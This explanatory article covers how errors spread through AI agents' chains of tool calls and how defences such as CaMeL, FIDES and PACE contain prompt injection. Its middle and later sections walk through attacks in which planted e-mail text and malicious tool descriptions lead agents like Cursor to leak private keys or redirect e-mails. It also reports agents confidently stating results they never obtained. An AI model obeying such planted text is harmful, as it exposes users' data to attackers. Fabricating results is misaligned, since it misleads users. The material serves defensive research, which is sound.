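To replace a customer's broken kettle, an agent may have to find the customer's record, look up the order, check the stock, read the delivery address and book a courier. Most of these calls use a value from an earlier one. If the first lookup returns the wrong customer, the other four calls can still run without an error message, and the kettle goes to the wrong person. Ordinary mistakes spread this way without an attack, but attackers can also exploit the chain by planting instructions in a tool's result.

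### A simple model and its limits

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. Then:

chance that the whole chain succeeds = *pⁿ*

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.95, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

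| Steps | Without a check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

In this model, an agent with the check can take fifty steps about as reliably as an agent without it can take ten.

Real agents fit the model only loosely. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, gave agents 108 tasks involving 32 applications, such as e-mail, spreadsheets and an online shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, completed 38.6% of them and took about 20 turns per task. A success rate of 95% per turn would give a similar result, about 36%. But when the researchers divided the tasks into three groups by their usual number of turns, the longest tasks were not significantly harder than the middle group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did slightly better on the longest tasks than on the middle group. The researchers suspect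 that agents often failed because they stopped before looking at enough of the available information.

Steps are not independent, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions. A later step can inherit an error, so that it produces a wrong result even though the agent carried it out perfectly. Agents also notice some errors and repair them. A slightly better model includes both. Let *e* be the chance that a step spoils work that was correct so far, *r* the chance that a step repairs work that was already wrong, and *cₙ* the chance that the work is correct after *n* steps:

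*cₙ₊₁* = *cₙ*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *cₙ*)*r*

If agents never repair anything, *r* is zero and the formula gives *pⁿ* again. If *e* is 5% and *r* is 20%, the work is correct after ten steps 81% of the time, and this figure never falls below 80%, however long the chain is. Even a modest ability to repair inherited errors therefore matters more than the length of the task. A repair can still come too late, since correcting the address does not bring back a parcel that has already left.

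### One error in a chain of sums

The value of *r* depends heavily on the kind of error. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do arithmetic in stages, each using the previous stage's answer. They introduced a single error near the start and counted how many later stages it corrupted. They tested five kinds of error in pipelines of three to seven stages and ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 750 runs.

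| Stages in the pipeline | Failed tool | Ambiguous instruction | Corrupted context, conflicting results or premature action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

The failed tool did no damage because the agent detected the failure and did the sum itself. The agent sometimes guessed the meaning of an ambiguous instruction correctly. The three kinds of error in the last column reached every later stage in every run.

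The tasks were very simple, which affects both results. An agent can add two numbers without a calculator, but it can't work out a customer's address without the database. When Chen and colleagues presented the same sums as a loan application, the agent recovered from only 70% of the tool failures. A wrong number in a chain of sums also makes the next answer wrong unless the agent replaces it, so the steady growth down the last column is partly built into the test, as the researchers acknowledge. The agent's failure to ever replace the wrong number is more informative than that growth.

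A stronger model barely helped. In a four-stage version of the test, neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor the smaller Haiku 4.5 ever recovered from corrupted context or premature action, and Opus recovered from conflicting results in only 10% of runs. Retrying didn't help either, because the agent repeated the step with the same bad input and got the same bad answer.

Giving the model something to compare its input with did help. When the researchers gave it the correct value from the previous stage and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the hidden errors. When they allowed corrections but didn't provide that value, it recovered from 8%, no better than before. A wrong number in a sum, like a thermostat command misheard as 23 instead of 22, doesn't look wrong on its own.

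### Finding where a failure began

The error a developer sees is often the result of an earlier one. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that each needed one tool call, and introduced faults at four points. A scoring program then traced each failure back to its source.

| Where the fault was | Tasks completed | Most common source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97.9% | – |
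| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% | Wrong tool (89.1% of failures) |
| The user's request | 77.3% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Running the tool, such as a timeout | 68.8% | Misjudging what happened (97.6%) |
| The tool's output | 45.5% | Wrong value (91.7%) |

If a confusing name leads a model to pick the wrong tool, for example, the model will probably fill in arguments that suit that tool. A simple log would record wrong arguments, although the mistake was in the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues call this a cascade. Cascades accounted for 35.2% of failures when the fault was in the tool's name or description, 63.8% when it was in running the tool, and 0.3% when it was in the tool's output.

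The last figure does not necessarily contradict the arithmetic test, in which bad data spread all the way down the chain. Cascade rates are calculated by tracing failures back to their source, whereas Chen and colleagues started with an error and followed its effects. In a task with one tool call, a misread result cannot affect a later call. Faulty output did the most damage of the four, as the table shows. The 63.8% is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that problems in running a tool expose earlier mistakes in choosing it or filling in its arguments, yet they trace nearly all of these failures to the running stage.

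To check whether the program had identified the right source of each failure, they took 98 failed tasks and worked out whether each would have succeeded if only that mistake had been corrected.

| Type of failure | Rescued |
|---|---|
| One error | 48 of 48 |
| One error that caused others | 23 of 28 |
| Several separate errors | 0 of 22 |

The researchers calculated the zero rather than observing agents try to recover 22 times and fail. It means that fixing one of several separate faults was never enough. The test's design may have contributed, because none of the failures in running a tool was rescued, and those tasks required the model to get several judgements right at once.

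Two small experiments with GPT-5.4 mini show why the source of an error matters. In one, obscure tool names were the problem, and putting a plain name next to each raised the model's score from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. In the other, which used confusing requests, telling the model to reason carefully about the arguments left its score at 21 of 30, because most of the wrong arguments came from choosing the wrong tool.

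Faults in two places at once can do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. With two moderate faults, models completed 44.8% of tasks, whereas their average scores with each fault alone imply about 55% if the effects were independent. With two severe faults, the completion rate was close to that expected from independent effects.

### A test for inherited errors

In a long session, almost every late mistake comes after some earlier one, so the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, use a stricter test. They count an error as inherited only if three things are true:

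1. The agent made no obvious new mistake in the current step.
2. The current step actually used a wrong result from an earlier one.
3. With that earlier result corrected, the current answer would probably be right, or close to it.

If an agent picks the wrong list of promising markets and later ranks the markets on that list correctly, the ranking inherits the error. If the agent picks the right list but then ranks an outdated version of it, the error is new, because the correct data was available. When an agent inherits an error and also adds a new one, the researchers record both and treat the new one as the main cause.

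Their benchmark has 68 data-analysis sessions, averaging 33 requests each. A request could depend on a result from many turns earlier. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Some of the drop occurred because later requests more often involved revising or undoing earlier work, which is difficult in itself. But when the researchers sorted 3,207 wrong answers from about half of the sessions, inherited errors were the largest group. Together with forgotten instructions and mix-ups between versions of the data, they made up 52% to 69% of these failures, depending on the model.

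Another AI agent sorted the failures. People who classified 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time, so the shares are approximate. The third condition also requires judging what would have happened if the earlier result had been correct. A developer who can rerun the session could test this directly by correcting that result and repeating the later step.

Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents were relying on results they had stored instead of checking them, which would let old errors persist.

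One experiment tested whether deleting stored results helps, by clearing GPT-5.4's saved variables once during each session while keeping the conversation. Sessions that had scored poorly in the original run improved slightly, and sessions that had scored well got much worse. Clearing the data does force an agent to rebuild its work, which can help or hurt, but the experiment probably exaggerates both effects because it used the same original scores to group the sessions and to measure the change. Some low scores would have risen and some high ones fallen on any second attempt.

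### What developers report

Errors in real agent software often arise where two components expect data in different forms. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, at 28.0%, followed by changes in other software the projects relied on, at 21.9%. In one case, a function in the Haystack framework returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values, and the program crashed. In another, the CAMEL framework built web addresses for research papers from unchecked identifiers, and the addresses didn't work.

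Another 47 of the faults were in the code that should detect and report failures. Some programs suppressed error messages and carried on with incomplete or incorrect data, which is harder to notice than a crash. MindsDB, a tool for connecting AI models to databases, failed to report errors during a deletion, so a user could have believed that the data was gone.

The researchers also surveyed 145 developers, and 84% said the study's categories covered the faults they had met. One respondent wanted more attention to output that has the right form but is logically wrong. Bug reports probably understate that problem, because people can only report faults they notice.

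### Loud failures and silent wrong values

A tool fails loudly when it returns an error message, and silently when it returns a wrong value in the normal format. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares the two in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. If false alarms were equally common in all trials, the agents actually detected about 88% of the loud failures and 44% of the silent ones.

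Telling the agents to check the result of every call did not close the gap. The extended-reasoning versions of the models noticed fewer failures than the ordinary versions.

An agent can notice a failure and still not recover from it. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, lowering it to 39.9%, compared with the 63.3% of cases in which two runs without any fault agreed with each other. Presumably the agent often had no other way to get what it needed. Because runs without faults differed so often, the test could easily have missed some of the harm done by silent errors.

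*PlanBench-XL* (2026) gives more direct evidence that silent errors spread. After a silent failure, agents put the wrong value into a later tool call in 42.2% of their follow-up steps. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 55.9%. After a loud failure it was zero, because no agent used an error message as data. Some agents still did not change their plan, and went on looking for tools to process the output that the failed tool should have produced.

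Agents can also give a false answer when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it received it, before retrying anything. A warning therefore has to arrive with the data, because one that appears only in a log would come too late.

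Errors that a tool reports seem to do agents relatively little harm. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model's tool calls produced errors and how many tasks the model completed. They suggest that agents can learn how a tool works from its error messages. Still, most models did worse in the runs that contained tool errors.

### How tools should report errors

A tool that can't get an answer should return an explicit error, never an empty or default value. An empty list of orders might mean that the customer has bought nothing or that the database didn't respond, and an agent that guesses wrong may tell the customer that their order doesn't exist.

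The error should also indicate whether trying again could work, since a timeout may pass but a refused permission usually won't. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents in the loud-and-quiet experiment called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. It also cites an audit of Model Context Protocol servers in which dedicated fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy. How much detail an agent needs is less clear. In another study the paper cites, agents that wrote database queries did about as well with the database's raw error messages as with more carefully designed feedback.

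Silent errors are harder to handle because the tool may not detect them. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools state where a value came from and how recent it is, which would let an agent reject an old price or an outdated address. Shah and colleagues advise developers to check data as soon as a model produces it and again before a tool uses it. These checks catch a missing field or a date in the wrong format, but they can't catch a wrong value in the right format.

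If a weather tool receives "Paris" instead of "Perris", it can return "Paris, France" along with the temperature, which gives the agent or the user a chance to notice the mistake. Many tools return only the number, and the mistake then stays hidden until someone compares the final outcome with what the user wanted.

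## Tool results taken as instructions, and how to contain them

A wrong value can enter a chain of tool calls by accident, but anyone who can write text that an agent will fetch can also insert wrong values or instructions on purpose. In prompt injection through tools, an attacker leaves instructions in an e-mail, a web page or a shared file, and a tool later returns them to the model.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this weighting is only learned, and nothing in the model's computation prevents a sentence in a web page from affecting the next tool call just as a sentence from the user would. Developers can't simply remove that influence, because the agent has to use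 what it reads. For example, if it looks up a delivery address, the parcel should go to the address it finds.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem by sending the database a fixed command first and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. This works because SQL, the database language, has a strict grammar that separates commands from data, which ordinary language lacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither careful prompting nor extra training reliably makes current models separate instructions from data.

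### Planted text in a tool's result

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A user asks an agent to summarise recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the e-mails, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address.

1. The agent calls the tool that reads e-mail.
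2. The application returns the messages, including the attacker's.
3. The model produces a call to the e-mail tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient.
4. The application runs the call, because it has the right form and the user has allowed the agent to send e-mail.

The attacker needs no access to the agent or the user's account. Sending an e-mail is enough.

Models don't always obey planted text. The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and 629 security cases that each combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. Narisetty and colleagues ran part of it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 58% of the Slack cases, 19% of the banking cases and none of the office cases. In one office task, the user asked how many appointments they had on 15 May. A calendar entry contained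 an instruction to forward a security code, but the agent only listed the three appointments. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the model ignored the planted text because the task only involved reading. In the banking and Slack tasks, the agent was already sending money or messages, so an extra payment or message was a smaller departure from the task.

### Misleading tool descriptions

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description. The application sends these descriptions to the model before any call, and the model relies on them to decide when and how to use each tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that a description can contain instructions the user never reads.

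In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private keys on the user's computer and pass them to the tool in an extra argument, and Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call first, but the approval window left out most of the arguments, so the user could not see the keys. The attack worked without the invisible characters described earlier.

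The second experiment used two servers, one trusted and one malicious. The trusted server offered a tool for sending e-mail. The malicious server offered another tool for adding numbers, whose description contained an instruction to change the recipient of every e-mail. Cursor then sent the user's e-mails to the attacker, even when the user had named somebody else. The attack changed only the recipient argument and didn't require the agent to call the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would have looked normal.

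A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, recommends that applications store a fingerprint of the approved version and check the description against it before each use. It also recommends showing users the full description and restricting the flow of data between servers. The company reported demonstrations but not success rates.

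In *PACE* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues ran MCPTox, a test with three types of misleading tool description, on three current models. Without a defence, the most successful type worked in 33% of cases on Qwen-3.8-27B, 57% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 87% on gpt-5.6-luna. The other two types worked in 23% to 26% of cases on gpt-5.6-luna, so an attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker writes the description.

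A fingerprint does not help if the first version was malicious. Li and colleagues also argue that a review before installation often can't establish whether a tool is safe. They imagine two e-mail tools with identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One tool's description contains instructions to use a fixed template, and the other's contains instructions to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examined only the code couldn't distinguish them. Reading the descriptions would expose the harmful tool in this crude example, but an attacker may be able to word a description so that a reviewer misjudges it. Li and colleagues conclude that when a review can't distinguish a safe tool from a harmful one, the system has to keep checking the tool's calls.

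### Incidents in 2026

The largest theft of 2026 involved an AI tool, though not necessarily prompt injection. In October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company named one of its own AI tools in describing the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the attacker used the tool on 20 October to help reach the computers of two more engineers. He says the other steps were conventional: a fake recruiter, malicious software, reused passwords and a deployment permission that was too broad.

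The theft is better evidence that giving an internal tool wide access is dangerous than that models mistake data for instructions. Segal does not claim that planted text steered the tool, and an intruder with an engineer's access could have instructed it directly.

Other cases from 2026 are demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four that appeared within about ten days in July. In one, Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another extension could therefore fake a click and make the assistant read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The faked click succeeded for a similar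 reason to planted text, because the assistant did not verify who had made the request.

### Marking, training and detecting

Many defences try to make the model ignore planted instructions, or to detect them before they do harm. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from extracting harmful information. The table covers most of those aimed at prompt injection.

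| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to look for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to look for attacks | 71% |
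| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two defences had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. But an attacker who knows about the second run can write text that makes the agent behave differently in each.

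Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large amounts of computing power, and the attacks on detectors could also use the detector's confidence score to improve. A real attacker may have neither advantage. But more than 500 people in an online contest, given only limited feedback, together succeeded in every scenario, with 265 successful attacks against spotlighting alone.

A planted instruction may look like an ordinary office rule, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also reject genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of defense among several.

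Training has improved since then, but more examples do not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study by researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They attacked one small model with two automated tools, then retrained it on each tool's successful attacks.

| Source of the training attacks | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
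|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. A gap of eight tasks in 40 could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the model learned little from the extra examples.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attacks with about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because the unprotected model was weak on them. This is a much better result than MetaSecAlign's, though the attacks were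 different and may have been weaker. One retrained model also completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, for example by sending more e-mails. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The measured figures are lower, probably because some cases were much harder to attack than others.

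### Limits outside the model

A different approach is to accept that planted text may fool the model, and have ordinary software refuse harmful calls. The simplest version is least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that only has to summarise a document does not need a tool for sending e-mail. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege in a list of security principles in 1975.

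Two results suggest that removing tools helps. Costa and colleagues tested a filter that prompts a model, before the task begins, to list the tools the agent will need. On AgentDojo, this cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 152 to 20. On MCPTox, Li and colleagues found that a list of permitted tools cut the success rate of the worst type of misleading description to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model.

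Removing tools doesn't help when the task needs a dangerous one. An agent that summarises e-mails and sends the summary must be able to send e-mail. Finer-grained defences such as Progent therefore check every call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. Other systems use information-flow control, which also takes into account where each argument came from.

### CaMeL, step by step

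CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user writes, "Find the minutes of Tuesday's meeting and e-mail them to Sarah." The company's e-mail rules require that the recipient's address come from the user or the user's contacts, and that the recipient already have permission to read the attached file.

1. A planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no files or messages. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Sarah's address and sends her the file.
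2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. When the search returns the minutes, the interpreter stores them with labels for where they came from and who may read them. The planning model does not receive the text.
3. If the program needs a detail from the file, such as the date of the next meeting, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the detail keeps the file's labels.
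4. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah's address | The user's contacts | No restriction |
| The minutes | A shared file that six people can edit | Those six people, including Sarah |
| An outside address written in the minutes | The same shared file | The same six people |

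The interpreter sends the minutes to Sarah because the call meets both rules. If somebody has planted an instruction in the minutes to send them elsewhere, it has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the second model, which might read it, can't call a tool.

Suppose the user had written, "Send the minutes to the address at the bottom of the page." An attacker who can edit the file could change that address. The program would extract it and try to send the e-mail. The interpreter would block the call because the address came from the shared file and the person it belongs to has no permission to read the minutes. The interpreter would also block an e-mail to a colleague who is in the user's contacts but can't open the file.

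According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL's main drawback is its limited flexibility. If the user writes, "Read Sarah's e-mail and do what she asks," the planning model can't write a complete program in advance, because the steps depend on an e-mail it isn't allowed to read. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but then an attacker can try to influence the user's decision.

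### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes along. Every piece of data has two labels, one for who may read it and one for who could have written or altered it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels follow simple rules:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

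If Sarah, Tom and Ana may read the minutes, and Tom, Ana and Lee may read the budget, then only Tom and Ana may read a summary of both. FIDES would block an e-mail to Sarah containing that summary, although she may read the minutes. Under the second rule, one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted.

These rules would soon halt an agent, because once the model read one untrusted e-mail, everything it produced afterwards would count as untrusted, including its next tool call. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results under a name, such as "e-mail 1", and giving the model only the name. The model can call a tool to send "e-mail 1" to Sarah without reading it, so the choice of tool and recipient remains trusted even though the e-mail's content is untrusted.

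Sometimes the model needs to know what an e-mail contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then ask a separate model, which has no tools, a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the e-mail asks for a meeting. An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. An attacker can still cause a wrong "yes" but can't fit a new instruction into it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

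The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, with nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks, but FIDES still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent, averaging 50% over the four settings compared with 84%. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the names of stored results. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better.

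However, a better model would not recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks these on purpose, because it would give a genuine bill and a planted one the same label.

The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES also depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful against the various agents, and excluded calls that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

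### PACE: checking each call against the request

PACE makes its decision immediately before each call, when the exact arguments are known. It first turns the user's request into permissions, which can limit the purpose, files, arguments, budget and time. In the minutes example, the permissions might cover one e-mail to Sarah with that file attached. Nothing the model later reads or writes can widen the permissions.

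PACE then makes two checks. One traces where the data in the call came from and proposes blocking the call if untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful action. The other compares the call's actual effects with the permissions. In a test on 198 AgentDojo cases, either check alone stopped every attack. But tracing alone reduced the share of tasks completed from 77% to 14%, while the permission check alone reduced it to 65%. Almost everything an agent does depends on outside data, so a rule based only on the data's origin blocks most useful work.

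Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on all of AgentDojo. Each cell below shows the success rate of the most effective of three attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 63% | 100% / 76% | 100% / 74% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35% | 28% / 60% | 36% / 57% |
| Progent | 3% / 58% | 62% / 64% | 69% / 63% |
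| PACE | 0% / 60% | 5% / 75% | 8% / 72% |

PACE performs much better than the other systems, but their results are hard to reconcile with earlier tests. In its developers' tests, CaMeL blocked every attack it was designed to stop, and Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of 1.0%. All these systems depend on rules that somebody has to write, so different rules or scoring methods could explain much of the discrepancy. Li and colleagues ran every system themselves and wrote PACE's rules for each benchmark using its public tools and task formats, which may have favoured PACE.

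The AgentDojo comparison does not include FIDES, but the same study tested it on WASP, a set of web tasks. The most effective attack succeeded in 24% to 40% of cases with FIDES and 5% to 19% without any defence. This is odd, because FIDES blocks calls, and the cause may be the way the study adapted it to tasks it was not built for.

The case for checking late is stronger on AgentDyn, a newer test. *StepGuard* (2026) describes its tasks as longer and says they require the agent to change its plans and sometimes to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Agents completed between 0% and 4% of these tasks with CaMeL and 61% to 74% with PACE, which is close to the rates without a defence. A program written before the agent has read anything is poorly suited to such work. In a smaller comparison on 60 AgentDyn tasks, however, PACE halved the completion rate, from 67% to 33%, so its effect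 on completion is less certain than the main results suggest.

PACE's mathematical guarantee also does not fully cover the version Li and colleagues tested. In the guaranteed version, every call that fails the tracing check stays blocked. The tested version can restore a blocked call if it passes the permission check, and can make certain preset repairs to a call without rechecking the result. Without this flexibility, PACE would presumably have completed far fewer tasks.

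### Adaptive attacks on outside limits

Most of the security results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from tests with fixed attacks, which had also made the earlier defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent's weakest point, a language model that can loosen the rules during a task. The attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already approved.

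| Setting | No defence | Progent, ordinary attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one, which is encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that its polite disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey. They tested one handwritten attack on one small model, with eight user tasks in each setting. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

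Li and colleagues used a more adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote the planted text after each failure, using PACE's decisions as feedback, for up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

The choice of those 30 cases matters more than their number, because the adaptive test left out the cases where PACE is likely to be weakest. In all 30, the attacker wanted something outside the permissions that PACE had derived from the user's request. Only 375 of AgentDojo's 629 cases are like this. In the other 254, the attacker's goal would pass PACE's authority test, so PACE would have to stop the attack in some other way.

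Still, these rules are harder for an attacker to get around than a detector. Rewording an injected instruction may fool a detector, but it doesn't change where an address came from or whether the user asked for a payment. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, or a component that still relies on a model's judgement.

### Permitted calls with wrong values

The rules in these systems check whether a call is allowed, not whether it is correct. If the search returns last month's minutes instead of Tuesday's, CaMeL will still send them to Sarah. Her address comes from the user's contacts and she has permission to read the file, so the call meets both rules. An attacker can exploit the same gap by changing a figure in the minutes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing an instruction for the summarising model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would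 send the empty summary, because its usual rule protects the choice of tool and recipient but allows untrusted text to affect the message. A stricter rule could require trusted content too, but then the agent could not summarise e-mail from strangers.

One of FIDES's own test runs shows a milder version of the problem. The task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, but not the amounts. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. AgentDojo scored this as a success, and it broke no rule, even though the model had acted on incomplete evidence.

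Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems normally trust whatever the user writes, so text that a user copies from a web page into a request becomes trusted. FIDES also treats a source as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Information can leak even when every label is right. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could learn something about private data from the way a program behaved, such as whether it stopped with an error. Similarly, someone who can observe which tools a FIDES agent calls may be able to guess what it has read.

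In a voice agent, the trusted request is the output of another component. If the recogniser writes "Paris" when the user said "Perris", the system treats the wrong city as the user's request, and it passes every check on where it came from. The same applies to the bank transfer that a tampered speech model adds to a transcript. An AudioHijack recording is easier to contain if the system labels it as untrusted, but an audio-native model that receives the recording and the user's voice together has no separate request to trust. AgentDojo's tasks are all text, so its results don't measure how well these limits work for spoken requests.

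## Checks made before and after an action

Suppose a user tells a voice agent, "Send Tom fifty dollars," and the speech recogniser returns "Send Tom fifteen dollars". Nobody has attacked the system. Permission rules would allow the payment, because Tom is in the user's contacts and the user did ask for a payment. Most other checks would catch the wrong amount only under certain conditions.

| Check | Would it catch the $15 payment? |
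|---|---|
| Format of the tool call | No, because 15 is a valid amount |
| Recogniser's confidence score | Only if "fifteen" scored low |
| Second, independent transcript | Only if it contains "fifty" |
| Confirmation by the user | Only if the user notices the amount |
| Bank's record after the payment | Not by itself, because the record matches the misheard request |

### Checking the form of the call

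A template for the payment call might require a recipient and a positive number. The misheard amount would pass this check, as would most of the wrong values in SpeechEvalX.

A spending limit of $1,000 would catch "fifty" misheard as "fifty thousand", but not a misheard amount below the limit. Payment card numbers are easier to protect because the last digit is calculated from the others, which lets software detect any single wrong digit. An amount has no check digit, so the agent has to compare it with another source, such as an unpaid invoice from the payee. Gifts and shared dinners usually have no invoice.

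### Passing on the doubt

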